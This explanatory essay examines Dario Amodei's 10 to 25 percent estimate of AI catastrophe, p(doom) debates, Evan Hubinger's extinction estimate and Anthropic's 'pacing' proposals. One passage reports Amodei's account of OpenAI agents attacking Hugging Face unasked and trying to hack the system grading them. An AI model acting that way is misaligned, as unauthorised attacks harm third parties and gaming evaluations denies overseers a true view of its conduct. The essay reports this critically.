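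The third row of the table gives a reason to be cautious about all such numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the median answer about loss of control was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the same difference had appeared in the 2022 survey and is unlikely to be chance. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If the wording can double the median answer of several hundred experts, the difference between Amodei's "10% or 20%" in July and his 10 to 25 percent in October means very little.

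The estimate depends even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent from an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the general question before the event began. People who choose to attend an event on the dangers of AI are likely to be worried already, and this one took place more than two years after the survey, when AI was much more capable. Some of the same selection applies to Amodei, who had helped found a company because he took these dangers seriously.

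### Whether to give a number at all

Isaac King argued against such figures generally in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong dated January 1, 2024. The term doesn't specify the outcome, the period, or what the speaker assumes will happen first, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so two people can give the same number and disagree, or give different numbers and agree. King also objected that quoting one's p(doom) can signal membership in a group that has thought about AI risk and put off people outside it.

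The ambiguity caused harm in Amodei's case. He had loosely described an outcome, and within three weeks NewsBusters had replaced it with a different one. But a headline writer can exaggerate "a serious risk" just as easily, so this doesn't show that he should have withheld the number.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different worry in a footnote on the *If Anyone Builds It* page, which is that a single probability doesn't show what the speaker expects people to do. Someone might say 80 percent because they think the world cannot prevent a disaster, or because they think it can but won't. If listeners mistake the second view for the first, they may give up, and the prediction could help cause the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Amodei's estimate has this problem too. It isn't clear whether he was assuming that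 governments would regulate AI, or that other companies would copy Anthropic's safeguards, as he was trying to get them to do.

They still think people should pay attention to the numbers, though they don't claim the estimates are accurate. In their view, even a 5 percent chance of killing every human being would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field, so it hardly matters whether the right figure is 5 or 25. This argument applies only in part to Amodei's estimate, because an unknown share of his 10 to 25 percent consists of disasters that humanity would survive. Under the invented figures above, there would be a 3 percent chance of extinction and an 11 percent chance of a disaster that humanity would survive. Many people would find that intolerable too, but their argument would not rest on extinction alone.

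The best reason for giving a rough number is that words alone are even vaguer. Amodei told Kahn he guessed that things would go really well, which would have sounded reassuring without the "10% or 20%" that followed. A number also gives critics something to hold a company to, as Control AI did. And people who commit to their own figure before hearing anyone else's are less likely to repeat one another.

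King objects mostly to numbers given without definitions, and definitions are easy to add. Christiano's two estimates are hardly more precise than Amodei's as forecasts, but for each one he specifies an outcome, a ten-year period, and the kind of AI he assumes, which is AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

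## How the estimate was repeated, altered and disputed, 2024 to 2026

On September 17, 2025, at a conference in Washington, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said. Axios quoted him as giving a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios also noted that he had given the 25 percent figure before. In October 2023, however, he had given it as the top of a range that started at 10 percent.

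The single figure looks more pessimistic than the range, but it may not describe the same outcome. In 2023 Amodei spoke of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, while "really, really badly" does not specify a scale. In the 2025 conversation he also said that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, and suggested taxing AI companies to support people through the change. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* combined these subjects in its headline, giving a 25 percent chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks".

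The sentence Windows Central quotes from Amodei does not mention jobs or security. He almost certainly did not mean ordinary job losses, which the same article describes as already under way. But if he was including mass unemployment or a national security crisis, the 25 percent covers more than the 2023 estimate did and is not evidence that he thought the original danger had grown. For example, if 10 of the 25 points stood for disasters that civilisation would survive, the remaining 15 percent would be well within his 2023 range.

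In June 2026, Amodei again gave a range of 10 to 25 percent, within a minute of Emily Chang of Bloomberg asking whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. A summary published with the transcript describes the outcome as "civilizational collapse". Since he returned to the range, the 25 percent he gave in 2025 was probably a quick answer to an unwelcome question rather than a revised estimate.

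The range had not moved, although in January 2026 Amodei (2026) had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. The two are consistent, because a danger can come closer without becoming more likely. Suppose that powerful AI brings a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, all of it in the five years after it arrives. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2027 both put the total risk at 20 percent, though the second has much less time to prepare.

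Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has since mixed the two statements. Its table lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, dates this to September 17, 2025, and cites the Axios article, but that article contains only the 25 percent figure, and the range dates from 2023. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) took the range from Wikipedia in September 2026 and described it as Amodei's apparent probability of "something bad happening". The numbers were right, and Amodei had reaffirmed them three months earlier, but this description omitted that they referred to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.

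### Hubinger's 10 percent

Ronacher had looked the figure up because Jacob Coxon, who worked on the main training stage of Anthropic's models, announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, at most four months at the latter, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Five days later, the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put Coxon's first post at 169 million views.

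Other people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings but reached far fewer readers. This time current employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he thought it more than 10 percent likely within the next decade. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

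Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10" percent is a stronger claim than the low end of Amodei's range, though the numbers are similar. Hubinger was estimating the chance of human extinction alone, within ten years, and set no upper limit. Amodei's range has no stated period and includes catastrophes that humanity would survive. If Amodei put the total risk at 25 percent, he would agree with Hubinger only if extinction by 2036 made up more than 40 percent of that risk. If he put the total at 10 percent, his estimate would fall just short of Hubinger's even if every catastrophe killed everyone by then.

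Nolan compares Hubinger's number with the 10 percent chance of losing control of AI that the typical AI researcher gave in the 2022 survey. The survey question covered more than extinction, so Hubinger was more worried than the similar figures suggest.

Within two weeks, some writers had replaced his ten-year period with a 2030 deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then describes the claim as a greater than 10 percent chance of destruction by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put the same date in its headline. The change may have come from paraphrasing "within the next decade" as "this decade", as paddo's summary does. It matters because a 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years comes to about 4 percent by the end of 2030. To reach 10 percent by then, the yearly risk would have to be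 more than twice as high.

Axios repeated Amodei's figure alongside Hubinger's, in two versions. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gave "a 10%-25% chance of a catastrophic outcome", which is close to what Amodei said in 2023. That week, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used his 25 percent from the year before, with his words "really, really badly". Each version is fair to Amodei on its own, but both appeared in articles about human extinction. Scribner's article also had a chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" by 2030, in which false information scored 12.8 percent. Few of those experts can have meant extinction by that term.

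Shendruk objects to using numbers at all, because no data supports them and a percentage makes a guess sound scientific. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) similarly objects to making up a number when the question is too complicated. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, gave an estimate of 10 to 20 percent on CNN in August, but said in the same interview that anyone making such an estimate was "just making a wild guess".

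This is largely right. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate. The estimates in Scribner's article run from 99.99 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field. People who know the same research would not disagree this much if the evidence settled the matter. But a number like Hubinger's is still evidence of what he believes. It is worth knowing that the person in charge of aligning Anthropic's models thinks they may well lead to everyone's death, even if his 10 percent could as easily have been 5 or 20.

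### Why slow down now

PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported on September 12, four days after Coxon's posts, that Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) uses "pacing" to mean that AI companies would keep training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

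Amodei gives two reasons for the change. First, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could produce new systems faster than people can understand them. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. By Amodei's account, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

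He argues that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in interesting ways, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on them before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

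The argument is plausible for research on scheming or runaway agents, which needs models capable of such behavior. It is weaker for other work, such as Anthropic's early interpretability research, which needed only tiny models and could have gone further with more time. Amodei also says pacing would give society longer to decide how to use AI, which is "surely a good thing". That would have been just as true in 2023, when legislators had barely started work on AI.

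He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step.

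In November Amodei followed this with a second essay, which turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let the evaluators in. The law would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the most advanced models more generally. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the law.

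### Whether a risk people can change can have a number

The second essay begins with whether the benefits of AI are worth the risks, a question Amodei says people were already asking before he founded Anthropic. Some of them imagined building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks this picture is wrong because the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. With the right choices, he writes, "we can make [the risks] very small".

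This doesn't contradict the probability of disaster Amodei has been giving since 2023, though it sounds awkward coming from him. A doctor can tell a smoker that he has a 20 percent chance of a heart attack and that he can halve it by quitting. The 20 percent includes the doctor's guess about whether he will quit.

Amodei's number can work in the same way. Let w be the chance that the world makes bad choices about AI, h the risk of catastrophe if it does, and s the risk if it chooses well. The overall risk is

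P = w × h + (1 − w) × s

and so

w = (P − s)/(h − s)

If "very small" means 1 percent and bad choices would lead to catastrophe half the time, an overall risk of 10 percent requires an 18 percent chance of bad choices, and 25 percent requires a 49 percent chance. These inputs are invented, but someone who holds both of Amodei's views must think either that the world is quite likely to choose badly or that choosing badly is extremely dangerous, and either belief would be a good reason to write essays on slowing down.

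The range was the same in June 2026 as in October 2023. This is puzzling because companies and governments made many choices in between that, on Amodei's view, should have moved the risk up or down. The good and bad choices may have cancelled out, but it is more likely that the range is so wide and rough that almost any news would leave it unchanged.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Amodei's claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He agrees that careless developers can make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he complains that Amodei hardly argues for the claim. This is a fair criticism of the passage. Amodei lists things that affect the risk, such as careful training and a willingness to hold models back, which shows only that the risk can fall, perhaps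 from 25 percent to 20 and no further. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence that is clearly on track also makes "very small" hard to accept without more argument.

### Building it anyway

Most people who heard these numbers in September simply thought that nobody should build such a thing. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. After such an announcement, no airline would be allowed to sell tickets.

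On September 13 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In paddo's view, this made matters worse. Coxon had suggested that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei proposed to continue more slowly. If the head of a company accepts that its product could kill everyone and carries on, paddo argues, the dispute is about who gets to be in control.

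Amodei's defence is that Boeing could protect passengers from its new plane by cancelling it, but if Anthropic closed, other companies would still build powerful AI, and in his view they would do it with less care. According to one summary of his June interview with Bloomberg, he said that Anthropic's actions lower the chance of catastrophe more than they raise it. A second summary adds that the company cannot guarantee safety.

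The 10 to 25 percent estimate is the wrong number for judging whether Anthropic should exist, because the defence depends on how the risk with Anthropic compares with the risk without it, and the estimate covers only the first. If the risk is 25 percent with the company and would be 27 percent without it, Anthropic removes two percentage points of risk, and building is defensible on this ground. If the risk would be 23 percent without it, Anthropic adds two points, and this defence fails. Amodei could give VandeHei the same answer in both cases.

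In Amodei's account, Anthropic could lower everyone's risk through a "race to the top". The second essay gives an example from hiring. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Rivals also copy research, and he told Bloomberg that some of them grudgingly do the right thing to avoid looking bad.

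Amodei says the race to the top works better when a company is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then running two races and drawing others into both. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think getting rivals to match them justifies the extra speed.

Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. The comparison above leaves out the possibility that Anthropic exists but doesn't lead. If the risk were 27 percent without Anthropic, 25 percent with Anthropic in the lead and 24 percent with it slightly behind, the company would be right to exist but should not lead.

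Nobody has measured any of these differences, and they are probably smaller than the error in the headline estimate. The people best placed to judge them also have a stake in the answer. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. The staff of a less careful company could believe the same about themselves and race for the same reason. That is a reason to want someone outside Anthropic to check its version, even though it may be true.

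Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 27 percent to 25 would not resolve the complaint that the public had no say in the remaining risk. Amodei proposes legislation to address that complaint.

### Fear as marketing

Others saw the warnings as advertising. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing". On this view, warning that a product might end the world attracts investors by making it seem powerful.

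Chang had raised a version of this in June about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld because of its hacking abilities. She asked Amodei about people who called the decision "just good marketing". He said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, and that cutting off access from China had cost it several hundred million dollars, a large share of its revenue at the time. The figures and the account of the motives are his own.

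The history is evidence against the simple form of the marketing charge. Amodei was already talking about AI destroying humanity in 2017, when he had no company to promote. Hubinger was replying to a resignation that Anthropic hadn't arranged, and the company's official response was a bland statement to CBS about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", so the scare was presumably not planned. Coxon made the opposite complaint, writing that executives sound sensible in the press and "express fear privately". Amodei seemed to accept something like this on September 13, when he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

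In July 2025, Fortune reported, Amodei reacted angrily to being called a "doomer" and denied wanting to control the industry. His January 2026 essay criticises "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of discussing it. In the first pacing essay he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, which gives him reasons besides commercial ones to want AI quickly.

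In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei means what he writes, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf thinks the pacing proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would gain from a law forcing its rivals to adopt tests it already carries out. He adds that Anthropic could revise its own part in the proposals whenever they got in its way.

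Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the government backs those supervisors. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. The arrangement could end up like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud. Ronacher similarly points out that METR already has strong ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He would rather companies publish their models' weights, so that no small group controls the technology, although that would let anyone remove the safeguards.

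Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Even in the first essay, Amodei asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators. In the second, published two months after Karpf's article, he asks for binding law on all five of its principles. The evaluators now at Anthropic are there by invitation. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic could no longer drop the rules when they became inconvenient, and its competitors would have to follow them too.
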